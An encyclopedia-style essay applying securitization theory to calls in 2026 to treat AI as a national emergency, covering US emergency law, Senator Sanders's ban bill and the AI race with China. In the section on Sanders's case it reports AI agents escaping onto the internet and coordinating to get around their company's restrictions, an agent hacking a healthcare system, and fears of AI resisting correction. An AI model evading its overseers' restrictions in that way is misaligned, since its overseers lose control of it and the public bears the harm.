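# Securitization theory and the declaration of AI as a national emergency

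## What securitization theory claims and what a national emergency is

In international relations, securitization theory describes how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, developed it at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute around the end of the Cold War. They argue that this happens through speech. Someone with standing presents an issue as a threat to survival and claims the right to deal with it by unusual means. If the people whose agreement matters accept this, the government can do things that ordinary politics would have ruled out. They call this whole process securitization. A national emergency in American law is narrower. It is a legal status that the president creates by declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and it activates powers that Congress has already written into other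 statutes.

Suppose two officials read the same test report on an AI model that can break into a power grid's control systems. One describes the model as a dangerous product and asks for a regulation with mandatory testing and fines. The other describes it as a threat to the nation's survival and asks for emergency powers. Even if they agree on every technical detail, the first request could lead to hearings and inspections, and the second to orders that take effect as soon as they are signed. A single speaker can also use both descriptions. When Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on 2 December 2026, he warned of the end of the human race and also, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), compared AI companies to restaurants that a health department would shut down.

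### Where the theory came from

Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the idea from Wæver's 1989 working paper, through his 1995 essay, to the 1998 book he published with Buzan and de Wilde, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They were joining a dispute about how broad security studies should be. Traditionalists limited the field to military matters. Stephen Walt defined it as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force", a definition that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) use as a contrast in *‘Securitization’ revisited*. On this view, threats exist in the world, and the analyst's job is to find and measure them. Others thought this left out most of what harms people. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg based a concept of security on four human needs (survival, development, freedom and identity), and a series of articles in the 1980s argued that the field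 should also cover the environment, welfare or migration.

In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver thought these reformers had conceded too much by accepting two of their opponents' premises: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better. If every human need is a security need, he argued, the word covers everything anyone might want from politics and no longer distinguishes one thing from another. Calling pollution a security problem also leads people to think in terms of attack and defense, and gives the state the leading role in the defense, whether or not it is any good at dealing with pollution.

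Wæver kept the core of the traditional concept of security and asked how other issues come to fall under it. On his reading of Clausewitz, war is special more because of the structure of the contest than because of the weapons. The outcome decides whether the state continues to exist as a sovereign unit, so it takes priority over every other question. A state could face a similar test in its economy or political system, and its leaders could then demand, as they do in war, that the issue come first and that any means be allowed. Buzan had already divided security into five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), and the 1998 book combined these sectors with Wæver's question. Security studies could now cover almost any subject without becoming the study of welfare, because the way people handled an issue determined whether it counted as a security issue.

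### The parts of a securitization

Wæver took his main concept from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some sentences perform an action rather than describe something. By saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, a couple marry. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts, and Wæver treats saying "security" as one. A representative of the state who says it moves an issue into a special category, and so claims a right to use whatever means will block the danger.

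His clearest example is communist Central and Eastern Europe during the Cold War. The *securitizing actor*, meaning the person or body that makes the claim, was the ruling party's leadership. The *referent object* is whatever the actor says is under threat and has a right to survive. Here it was the socialist system, which the leaders did not much distinguish from their own position in it. A strike or a visit from a Western church group could then appear to be an attack on the system, even if another government might have seen no threat. The *extraordinary measures*, meaning the steps the leaders used the threat to justify, were repression by the security apparatus at home and, in the last resort, tanks from allied governments.

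The last element is the *audience*, the people whose acceptance the actor needs. Wæver's account of 1989 suggests that this can be the elite rather than the population. The regimes had long lacked popular legitimacy, and their economies had done badly for most of a decade, but they had survived both problems. He argues that what changed in 1989 was that they lost support within the elite. In earlier crises the party had sacrificed its old leader, a new one had called for order to be restored, and the loyal inner circle had backed him. In the final crisis, nobody wanted to be the leader who had to make that call. Wæver calls this a speech act failure. He admits that it surprised even analysts who had been studying security as a speech act and should have expected that such acts can fail.

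The Copenhagen School uses two terms because an attempt at securitization can fail. A *securitizing move* is the claim that something threatens survival and needs extraordinary measures. It becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it. This audience requirement was a change of view, or at least of emphasis. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is, by definition, a security problem when the elites declare it to be one, but in the 1998 book a declaration that persuades nobody remains a move. The change makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply, because its founders gave little guidance on how to recognize acceptance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka count the audience among the least developed concepts in the original framework, and they quote Wæver conceding that the term needs a better definition.

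### The scale from non-politicized to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place every issue on a scale that runs from *non-politicized* through *politicized* to *securitized*. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and hardly anyone argues that it should. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on it, and opponents object through the usual channels. People treat a securitized issue as a threat to survival, and the usual rules no longer bind those who respond to it.

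The scale measures how an issue is handled, which can be a poor guide to how much harm the issue does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an encyclopedia-style entry on the theory, compares traffic accidents with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year, but societies accept them as a fact of life. Terrorism has been at the securitized end of the scale since 11 September 2001, and governments have used it to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

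Position also varies by country. According to Wæver, Western governments in Cold War Europe felt safe from internal upheaval and limited their security concerns to missiles and armies. Eastern governments regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as potentially destabilizing, so an exchange that was ordinary social life in the West could be a security matter in the East. Much of the diplomacy of the 1970s and 1980s, including the talks on human rights under the Helsinki Accords, was in effect bargaining over what should count as a security matter. Western supporters of détente hoped that removing some of the threats the Eastern regimes could point to would leave those regimes with fewer excuses for repression.

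*Desecuritization* is a shift back toward ordinary politics, and the Copenhagen School generally prefers it. It does not mean leaving people exposed. In Wæver's vocabulary, "security" describes a situation with a security problem and a response to it, while "insecurity" describes one with a security problem and no response. Neither term applies when there is no security problem. An issue that returns to ordinary politics may still get a large budget and strict laws, but it loses its claim to override everything else.

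### What makes a claim more likely to succeed

The 1998 book gives three *facilitating conditions*, circumstances that raise the odds of acceptance without guaranteeing it.

One factor is the form of the claim. In a securitizing move, the speaker claims that there is a threat to survival, that a point of no return is close, and that there is a way out if we act now. An Eastern European party leader who complained that strikes were reducing output was making an economic argument. If he said that the strikers were making counter-revolution possible, and that socialism would be lost unless the authorities restored order at once, his claim had the form of a securitizing move.

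Another condition is that the audience regards the speaker as entitled to make such a claim. Such speakers usually have authority, although not necessarily in government. The book's list of possible securitizing actors, as Baele and Thomson give it, includes lobbyists and pressure groups as well as political leaders and bureaucracies. The events of 1989 show why this condition matters. The offices from which earlier leaders had called for order still existed, and leaders could still use the familiar words, but they no longer had the authority that had made officials obey.

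The remaining condition concerns the features of the threat. A speaker can more easily persuade people that they are in mortal danger by pointing to something they already consider dangerous, such as tanks on a border. A slow or unfamiliar process takes more explaining. This is the only condition that concerns the danger itself, but it still depends on the audience's existing sense of what is dangerous, which can include harmless things with a frightening history and leave out lethal things with no history.

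### Why the theory leaves open whether the threat is real

Securitization theorists ask who gains powers when something is called a security matter and which arguments this cuts short, rather than whether the threat exists. This focus is easily mistaken for a claim that threats are imaginary, and some of the field's own phrases encourage the mistake. Thierry Balzacq, for example, once defined securitization as the "linguistic manufacture of threats".

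Whether an audience accepts something as a threat is a separate question from how dangerous it is. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open their review with George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, though the facts did not support this. Wæver argued against treating environmental damage as a security issue, partly because security had always been about one will trying to override another and pollution is mostly unintentional. He added that the lack of intent makes the danger no less serious.

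The communist leaders said that popular movements and contact with the West endangered the survival of their system, and they were right, since it did not survive 1989. Their claim was a fair description of the danger, but it was also a bid for unlimited power, and securitization theory is about that bid. By the same reasoning, a person could believe that advanced AI may kill everyone and still doubt that emergency powers are the right response.

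Because of this restraint, securitization theory can help an official understand what declaring an emergency would set in motion, but not how large the danger is or how soon it will arrive. She needs to know both to decide whether to declare one.

### How a national emergency works in American law

American law has its own procedure for declaring emergencies, and persuasion plays only a small part in it. The Congressional Research Service report *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains why the procedure exists. In the early 1970s, the Senate set up a special committee to study what would happen if it ended the only national emergency known to be active, which President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The committee found three more that no one had formally ended, concerning a banking crisis, a postal strike in 1970, and foreign trade and currency controls in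 1971. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers based on the old declarations after two years and set rules for new ones.

The Act is codified at *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*. Only the president can declare a national emergency under it. He must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He does not need Congress to vote first, and the Act does not define "national emergency."

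Under section 1631, a president who declares a national emergency cannot use any emergency power until he specifies the provisions of law under which he or other officers will act, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. Each provision is a separate statute with its own limits. One of them, section 2808 of Title 10, covers military construction, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* counts three times that presidents have activated it. Declaring AI a national emergency would therefore give the president only the powers in the statutes he specified.

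The scope of a national emergency can be quite narrow. Executive Order 13920, which President Trump signed in 2020, declared an emergency over foreign-supplied equipment in the electricity grid, and its definitions cover items as specific as circuit breakers and generation turbines. An emergency order has already addressed AI. Executive Order 14105 of 2023 declared an emergency over American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies.

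An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before that date, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The Act doesn't limit how many times the president can do this. The president can also end the emergency at any time by proclamation, and Congress can end it by joint resolution. The resolution can spend up to fifteen days in committee, and a floor vote must follow within three days. When an emergency ends, the president can no longer use the powers it made available, but penalties already incurred under it still stand.

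A small amendment in 1985 shifted the balance between the branches toward the president. According to the U.S. Code, the Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the president. Congress now needs a joint resolution enacted into law, so the president who declared the emergency can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.

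Congressional oversight has been even weaker in practice. The Act directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether an emergency should end. The Congressional Research Service found that a Senate committee held such reviews in 1980 for President Carter's emergency over Iran. It found no public record of any later discussion of ending an emergency until a member introduced a resolution in the 2005–2006 Congress. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to terminate an emergency, and one had become law. The president must also report to Congress on what each emergency costs, but these reports do not help end it.

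The Act does not cover every kind of emergency. The president can declare a disaster under the Stafford Act, which has its own conditions and powers, and some other statutes let officials below the president declare an emergency.

### Why a securitizing move is different from a legal declaration

A legal declaration of emergency is a speech act in Austin's original sense, and a purer one than any of Wæver's examples. If the right person says the words and follows the procedure, the emergency exists, whether or not anybody believes in it. A securitizing move, by contrast, works only if people believe it. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that a senator's announcement of a national emergency has no legal effect, because only the president has the power to declare one. The announcement may still be a securitizing move, and it may succeed.

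A securitizing move and an emergency declaration can each occur without the other. Few declarations are signed without a securitizing move, because the text of the order usually describes some threat. But it is easy to find declarations that stayed in force after the move had ended. When the Senate committee found the forgotten emergencies, they still had full legal force, though nobody was still trying to convince anyone of the dangers behind them.

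| | Legal declaration in force | No legal declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone is making a securitizing move** | Truman's emergency of 1950 against "communist imperialism", at the time he declared it | Sanders's speech of 2 December 2026, which, as Gioino notes, could not invoke a president's power |
| **No one is making a securitizing move** | The forgotten emergencies that, according to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate committee found still active in the early 1970s | Road safety, which governments handle through ordinary law although traffic kills more people than terrorism |

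## How AI is presented as a threat to survival

The effect of Sanders's speech depends on whether people accept his claim. It has the form that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe: a threat to survival, a point of no return that is close, and a way out. American officials who want to build AI faster argue in much the same form, but for them the danger is that China will take the lead, and the way out is to speed up.

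### The threat and the point of no return

According to the Hindustan Times, Sanders warned about jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy, and said that the future of the human race was an even bigger worry. Governments already deal with most of these dangers, and only the last is a threat to survival in the Copenhagen School's sense. A country that loses millions of jobs can still hold elections and change its policy, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. The words "national emergency" suggest that the referent object is the nation, but his case for a ban depends on it being humanity.

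In Sanders's account, the point of no return is the loss of human control. He told the Senate, as Common Dreams reported, that most scientists think AI could become smarter than humans in the very near future, and that it might then escape control. A legislature that regulates too little can usually correct its mistake later, but Congress could not if AI systems were able to resist correction. Sanders therefore wants Congress to act before anyone can be sure the danger is real, but his difficulty is that nobody can see the point of no return approaching.

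He tried to make the threat visible by listing recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a days-long outage in a classified National Security Agency communications system. He added that the British prime minister had counted more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that the Australian prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent hacked the country's healthcare system. He said all this could be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns in finance, healthcare, transport, water and electricity.

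Some of these incidents are stronger evidence than others. The British figure concerns people using AI to attack computers, which is a serious problem but does not show that anyone has lost control of an AI system. The outages may have had nothing to do with AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Only the Australian breach, if it happened as Sanders described, involved an AI system acting on its own in a way its makers had not intended, and that falls far short of extinction.

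Sanders had a better example when he announced his bill in September. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how, in July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The press release quotes some of the messages the agents exchanged, including "We should obey collective". Wæver kept pollution apart from security partly because it is mostly unintentional. Messages like this one make AI look less like pollution and more like an opponent. They are good evidence that the agents coordinated, but much weaker evidence that the agents had a will of their own.

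Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum analyzed arguments of this kind in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), which examines how computer networks became a security matter and uses the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia as its main case. They use the word *hypersecuritization* for the claim that a failure in one network will cascade through everything that depends on it, until the economy and the state stop working. No cyberattack had done this, so speakers had to rely on analogies with other disasters. They could also make the scenario more believable by linking it to people's everyday experience with their own computers. Sanders's move from failed email to failed water and electricity follows this pattern closely.

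### Borrowed authority and technification

A senator has the standing to make a securitizing move, but Sanders does not claim to understand the technology, and he asked his listeners to trust the experts rather than his opinion. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, who puts the chance of AI leading to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. He also quoted Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, who said we still do not know how to make sure the machines won't turn against us. Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* adds a quotation from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and said that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans.

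Sanders also relied on company heads, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their warnings are useful to him because a manufacturer who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interest. Amodei had just given him a new example. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Anthropic was going to delay training its next frontier model while it strengthened its safety measures. (Common Dreams went further and called this a halt to development.) But such warnings may also serve the industry. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some critics consider talk of an AI apocalypse another form of industry hype, because it implies that the product is very powerful.

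The experts' claims also don't establish the urgency that Sanders needs. Hinton's estimate covers a few decades, and Musk said that humans are unlikely to still be in control in ten years. Either claim would justify a great deal of regulation, but neither shows that Congress must act this winter rather than next.

Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term *technification* for presenting a security issue as one that only people with technical knowledge can judge, and treating their judgment as politically neutral. Like securitization, which takes a question out of ordinary debate by claiming that there is no time to argue, technification is a speech act that does so by implying that most people are not qualified to argue. The two reinforce each other. A citizen who doubts that the electricity grid is in danger cannot check, and she may feel irresponsible if she delays action while she tries to find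 out.

People who test models are still needed to answer technical questions, such as whether a model can evade a shutdown command. But how much risk a society should accept, who should bear it and what people should give up to reduce it are political questions, on which Hinton has no more authority than anyone else. Technification is the step from the technical questions to the political ones, and it is easy to miss when the same expert answers both in a single sentence. Much of the expertise on AI also belongs to the companies under discussion, which is a further problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) that no third party can validate what the company says.

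Sanders technifies only the threat. He lets the experts establish the danger but does not leave the response to them, least of all to those who run companies. When he announced the bill, he said that the American people and people throughout the world must determine humanity's future. Politicizing the response in this way is more democratic than leaving both the threat and the response to experts, but critics can object that he trusts company heads when they describe the danger and distrusts them on everything else.

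### What Sanders wants Congress to do

Sanders's proposed solution is legislation. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, he and Texas Democratic congressman Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence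 everywhere.

Under the summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. Matching human performance is a surprisingly low threshold for superintelligence, and the September press release instead describes systems that surpass human intelligence. Axios reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI as capable as a person at most mental work. If he was right, the ban could cover a model that customers already use, even though Sanders presents the ban as a precaution against future machines.

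These measures may not be extraordinary in the Copenhagen School's sense. A permanent ban on a whole class of technology is unusual, as are prison terms that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But Congress would enact the ban by the normal procedure, after hearings and votes, and a civilian regulator would apply it through published rules. Other leaders have used the kind of claim Sanders makes to free themselves from legislatures, whereas he is using it to ask Congress to pass a law.

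The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reported that Sanders had called on Donald Trump to act, but the passages it quotes suggest he was addressing Congress instead. He demands action from Congress, and the "Mr. President" he addresses is, by Senate custom, whoever is presiding over the chamber. If Congress is the audience, it has been slow to respond. Gioino notes that the bill had not moved since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, though Sanders plans to bring it back in January.

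### The "boy who cried wolf"

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a reply arguing that the speech's framing could do harm. If Sanders calls the present moment an emergency, the institute argues, people may not listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack. It compares this to the "boy who cried wolf". Fears of thinking machines go back at least to the 1950s, and the institute cites more recent alarms over the Y2K computer bug and over GPT-2, a language model that some people in 2019 thought too dangerous to release and that now looks basic.

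GPT-2 is a good example for Cato's purposes, since OpenAI released the full model and nothing terrible followed. Y2K is a worse example because companies and governments spent years repairing their software beforehand. That little went wrong may show that the alarm was exaggerated, or that it led people to prevent the problems.

Cato's other main objection is to Sanders's summary of his position, that he would "rather be safe than sorry", which suggests that caution has little downside. Cato argues that if developers need government approval before they can build, the public loses the best outcomes along with the worst, and quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who asks what would have happened if officials had told captains never to leave port. Cato gives examples of AI already making people safer, including systems that help in natural disasters, identify hazards at worksites and find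 cooling towers likely to harbor Legionnaires' disease.

Sanders granted that his critics might be right and that AI might develop safely without safeguards from Congress. But people who call him an alarmist, he said, are asking the public to trust the decency and honesty of the billionaires who own the AI companies. His office had already argued in September that the companies do not deserve that trust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to stop or pause if their systems outpaced their safety measures, and in its view none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

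Sanders only partly addresses what caution would sacrifice. He says he is no Luddite and that AI under proper oversight can help with healthcare and research. The pause would mostly cause delay, because none of Cato's examples needs a superintelligence and the pause would end once the regulator had rules in place. The ban on superintelligence has no end date, so if such a system could be made safe and would cure diseases that people cannot, the ban would permanently prevent those cures. Saying that it is better to be "safe than sorry" does not explain why that trade is worth it.

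Cato's argument about crying wolf assumes that a recognizable emergency will come later and that the government should save its credibility for it. If Sanders is right about the loss of control, the first unmistakable emergency might also be the last, leaving nothing to save that credibility for. But anyone who fears something irreversible can make this argument at any time, whatever the evidence. The disagreement is therefore about how close the point of no return is, and Sanders offered less evidence for this than for any other part of his speech.

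### The nation as referent object

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, describes a different danger, that of falling behind in AI. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes what he told the Wall Street Journal after Trump chose him in October 2026 to lead a White House task force on AI, "The risk of not being first is high." He said that falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. He named the competitors as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in a later television interview, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

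Clayton talks about risk rather than survival, so his remarks alone are a fairly mild securitizing move. Trump, by contrast, presented the AI race as final in a September post that LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI* reproduces: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the winner of the race wins everything, then a rival pulling ahead is a point of no return, and an American pause brings that point closer.

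Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, described both dangers to a U.S. House committee on competition with China in June 2025. He said the United States and China are in two races. One is for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The other is toward superintelligence, in which he sees humanity racing against time and its own creation. For the commercial race, he recommended deregulation and acceleration. He said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and suggested a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

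| | Humanity as referent object | The nation as referent object |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | AI systems that escape human control, whoever builds them | A rival state that builds more capable AI |
| **Point of no return** | People can no longer correct or shut down the systems | The rival takes a lead that the nation cannot recover |
| **What a pause would do** | Give people time to make rules | Give the rival time to catch up |
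| **China's part** | A possible partner in an agreement | The main opponent |
| **Way out** | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Sanders); seek a verified treaty (Beall, on superintelligence) | Be first (Clayton); deregulate and accelerate (Beall, on commercial AI) |

Beall avoids contradicting himself by assigning each referent object a different technology, but this works only if the technologies can be kept separate. The same companies, chips and research serve both, so a country that accelerates its commercial AI may also accelerate the technology it wanted a treaty on.

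The referent object does not determine the policy by itself, either. An official who cared only about the United States could still support a ban if she believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, because it would endanger Americans whichever country built it. Casar makes this argument when he says that superintelligence could risk the security, freedom and lives of Americans. An official who wants to protect the nation by accelerating AI development must also believe that the leading country can control what it builds. Clayton assumes this when he says that being first will help the United States deal with the risks.

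Still, the two claims tend to accompany different approaches to governing. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of twenty-five American statements by government agencies, technical organizations and media, finds two ways of talking about AI as a security issue. Some speakers emphasize concrete adversaries, which makes extraordinary measures seem legitimate. Others emphasize risk and favor prevention through traditional regulation. Clayton's list of hostile states fits the first approach. Sanders mixes the two, describing a threat as large as any adversary could pose but proposing mainly a regulator as the remedy.

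### How the race becomes an argument against regulation

The extraordinary measure that governments justify by the AI race is often the removal of rules rather than a new power. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice," in which governments give up safety oversight because they believe this will bring AI dominance, and that dominance will bring security. Each government cites the other's progress as its reason, so deregulation by one gives the other an excuse for more. The title alludes to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself.

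Abiri argues that the sacrifice does not bring the benefits its supporters expect. They expect a lasting lead, but he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also disputes that innovation will speed up, because he thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about what they may be liable for. Supporters expect more security as well, but weaker oversight makes it easier for adversaries to use AI for disinformation, terrorists to get help with biological weapons, and companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

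Sanders's point about the lead is his strongest, because he takes the race as given and questions only the value of winning it. A supporter of the race could reply that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. That is possible, but the systems would then be changing faster than people could check them, which is the danger Sanders has in mind.

The race claim also changes how people see those who disagree. In the same September post, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, said that only China was happy about it, and ended with a warning to traitors. Someone who asks for mandatory testing then appears to be helping the enemy rather than expressing a view about product safety. The communist leaders Wæver describes treated strikes in much the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder; Stan (2026), in *Bessent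 says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that he also told AI companies to take responsibility for their risks.

Supporters of regulation sometimes cite the race with China to make their case. Clark argued on Fox News that the United States would fall behind China if it waited for a major accident before setting standards, and that a country stays ahead by not gambling with public safety. This argument may appeal to officials who care most about China, but it ties the case for safety standards to the race, so that case weakens whenever a standard would slow the country down.

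### Why claims on behalf of humanity tend to fail

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver had noticed that securitization theory worked best for states and similar groups, which can easily present one another as threats. Finding an audience for a claim about all of humanity is harder. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term *macrosecuritization* for claims above the level of the individual state, which can combine many smaller security issues into one story. The Cold War is the standard example. Governments in both blocs treated local conflicts and domestic opponents as part of a single struggle over how the world should live. Claims that nuclear weapons or climate change threaten everyone are also macrosecuritizations, but they present rivals with a shared threat instead of presenting them as threats to each other.

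Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why claims that humanity is in danger fail. According to the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that no world body has the authority or the means to act for humanity's security, so the great powers decide. Their leaders face two competing accounts of the danger. In what Sears calls humanity securitization, the threat is to humankind and the powers must act together. In national securitization, the threat is to the nation and comes from another power. Humanity securitization fails when leaders fear the other power more than the shared threat. Which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the power and interests of the domestic groups that make security claims, and on what leaders themselves believe about threats.

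In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether a security policy for the whole species would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Their question raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes that AI will be presented as a threat to all of humanity. Since humanity cannot speak for itself, some government or group of experts has to speak for it, and others may reasonably suspect that the speaker is also pursuing its own interests.

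Sears studied three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case ended with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy. The United States would eliminate its bombs, but only after the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one, and violations would be punished automatically (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). A United Nations commission approved the plan on the last day of 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it and it failed. From the Soviet side, the plan meant giving up the chance to build a bomb while the United States, the only country that had any, kept its own for the time being.

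The biological weapons treaty did better, in that both superpowers signed it in 1972. However, the United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, when it had a large nuclear arsenal and saw little military use for them. The treaty also had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it with a vast secret program. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the treaty did not get either power to give up weapons it still wanted.

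AI resembles atomic energy in its dual nature and in the bargaining problem it creates. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that many early proposals for nuclear control began from the fact that the technology offered energy as well as bombs. AI also offers both benefits and dangers, and governments badly want the benefits. Whoever pauses first has to trust the others to follow, and whoever is ahead will want proof before giving up the lead. But a ban on AI is harder to verify, because people can copy software, while nuclear material is physical and hard to make. Verification would be easier if inspectors could track the large stocks of specialized chips that training requires.

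Three cases are few for a general theory, and the AI case cannot serve as evidence that AI will follow the pattern. Sears died in March 2023, before the incidents that Sanders cites, when the process he was studying had barely begun. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) agree that nobody has yet successfully macrosecuritized nuclear weapons or climate change, but they find the existing explanations ad hoc. They instead explain the failures by how people think about time, since accepting such a claim means regarding humanity's time as potentially finite.

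Sears's variables still help show what has changed. The balance of power looks unfavorable, as it did in 1946, with one country ahead and another close enough to hope to overtake it. The domestic groups are less predictable. The government owned the atomic bomb, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems and have enormous sums at stake, which should lead them to support treating AI as a matter of national security. Some people in the field have promoted that view, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who applied it to superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's theory to criticize him for being too pessimistic about international collaboration and hardly considering a pause. Yet in September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. The atomic case has no equivalent of manufacturers asking for restraint,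 although Clark, for one, wants both to restrain AI and to keep the American lead over China.

Leaders' beliefs are the hardest to determine. Trump said in late September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). A few days later, Stan reported, Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. A warning system is a much smaller step than a pause, and two governments can want one without agreeing that humanity comes first. Each only has to fear that an accident in the other country could reach its own territory, or that it might mistake the accident for an attack.

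## What turns the claim into emergency measures

A president who came to share Sanders's fear could immediately declare a national emergency over AI, without persuading anyone first. This is awkward for securitization theory, which requires an audience to accept the claim, because American law seems to let one person skip that step. Whether the president would really be skipping it depends on who the audience is, which scholars have debated for two decades.

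### Whose acceptance counts

The 1998 book describes the audience as the people a speaker tries to convince to accept exceptional procedures. This leaves out whether those people have any power to grant or refuse what the speaker wants. The test of acceptance is also loose. In a passage quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, the founders ask only that the claim "gain enough resonance" for someone to be able to justify emergency measures. Nobody has a good way to measure resonance, and a researcher who already knows that emergency measures followed will be tempted to conclude that there was enough of it.

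In 2005 Thierry Balzacq pointed out a contradiction in securitization theory. The theory treats saying "security" as a speech act in Austin's sense, like a couple's "I do", which takes effect whatever the audience thinks, yet it also holds that the audience's opinion matters. Balzacq resolved this by treating a securitizing move as an attempt at persuasion. He argued that its success depends on the circumstances, what the listeners already fear, and how much power the speaker and listeners each have.

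He also distinguished two kinds of support a speaker may want from listeners, *moral* and *formal*. Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert use war to illustrate the distinction in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, an article published by INSS, an Israeli research institute. A government going to war wants the public's moral support, but it needs formal support from whichever institution can legally authorize the fighting.

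Mark Salter argued in 2008 that a speaker may face several audiences at once. He distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, which differ in who may speak and what counts as proof. His main case was the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, which the government set up after 11 September 2001 to screen airline passengers. During a review a few years later, the authority argued that the terrorist threat to aviation called for a wider mandate, with more access to intelligence and the freedom to profile passengers' behavior. The expert panel and the transport minister agreed about the threat but not that the authority needed more power, and it got none.

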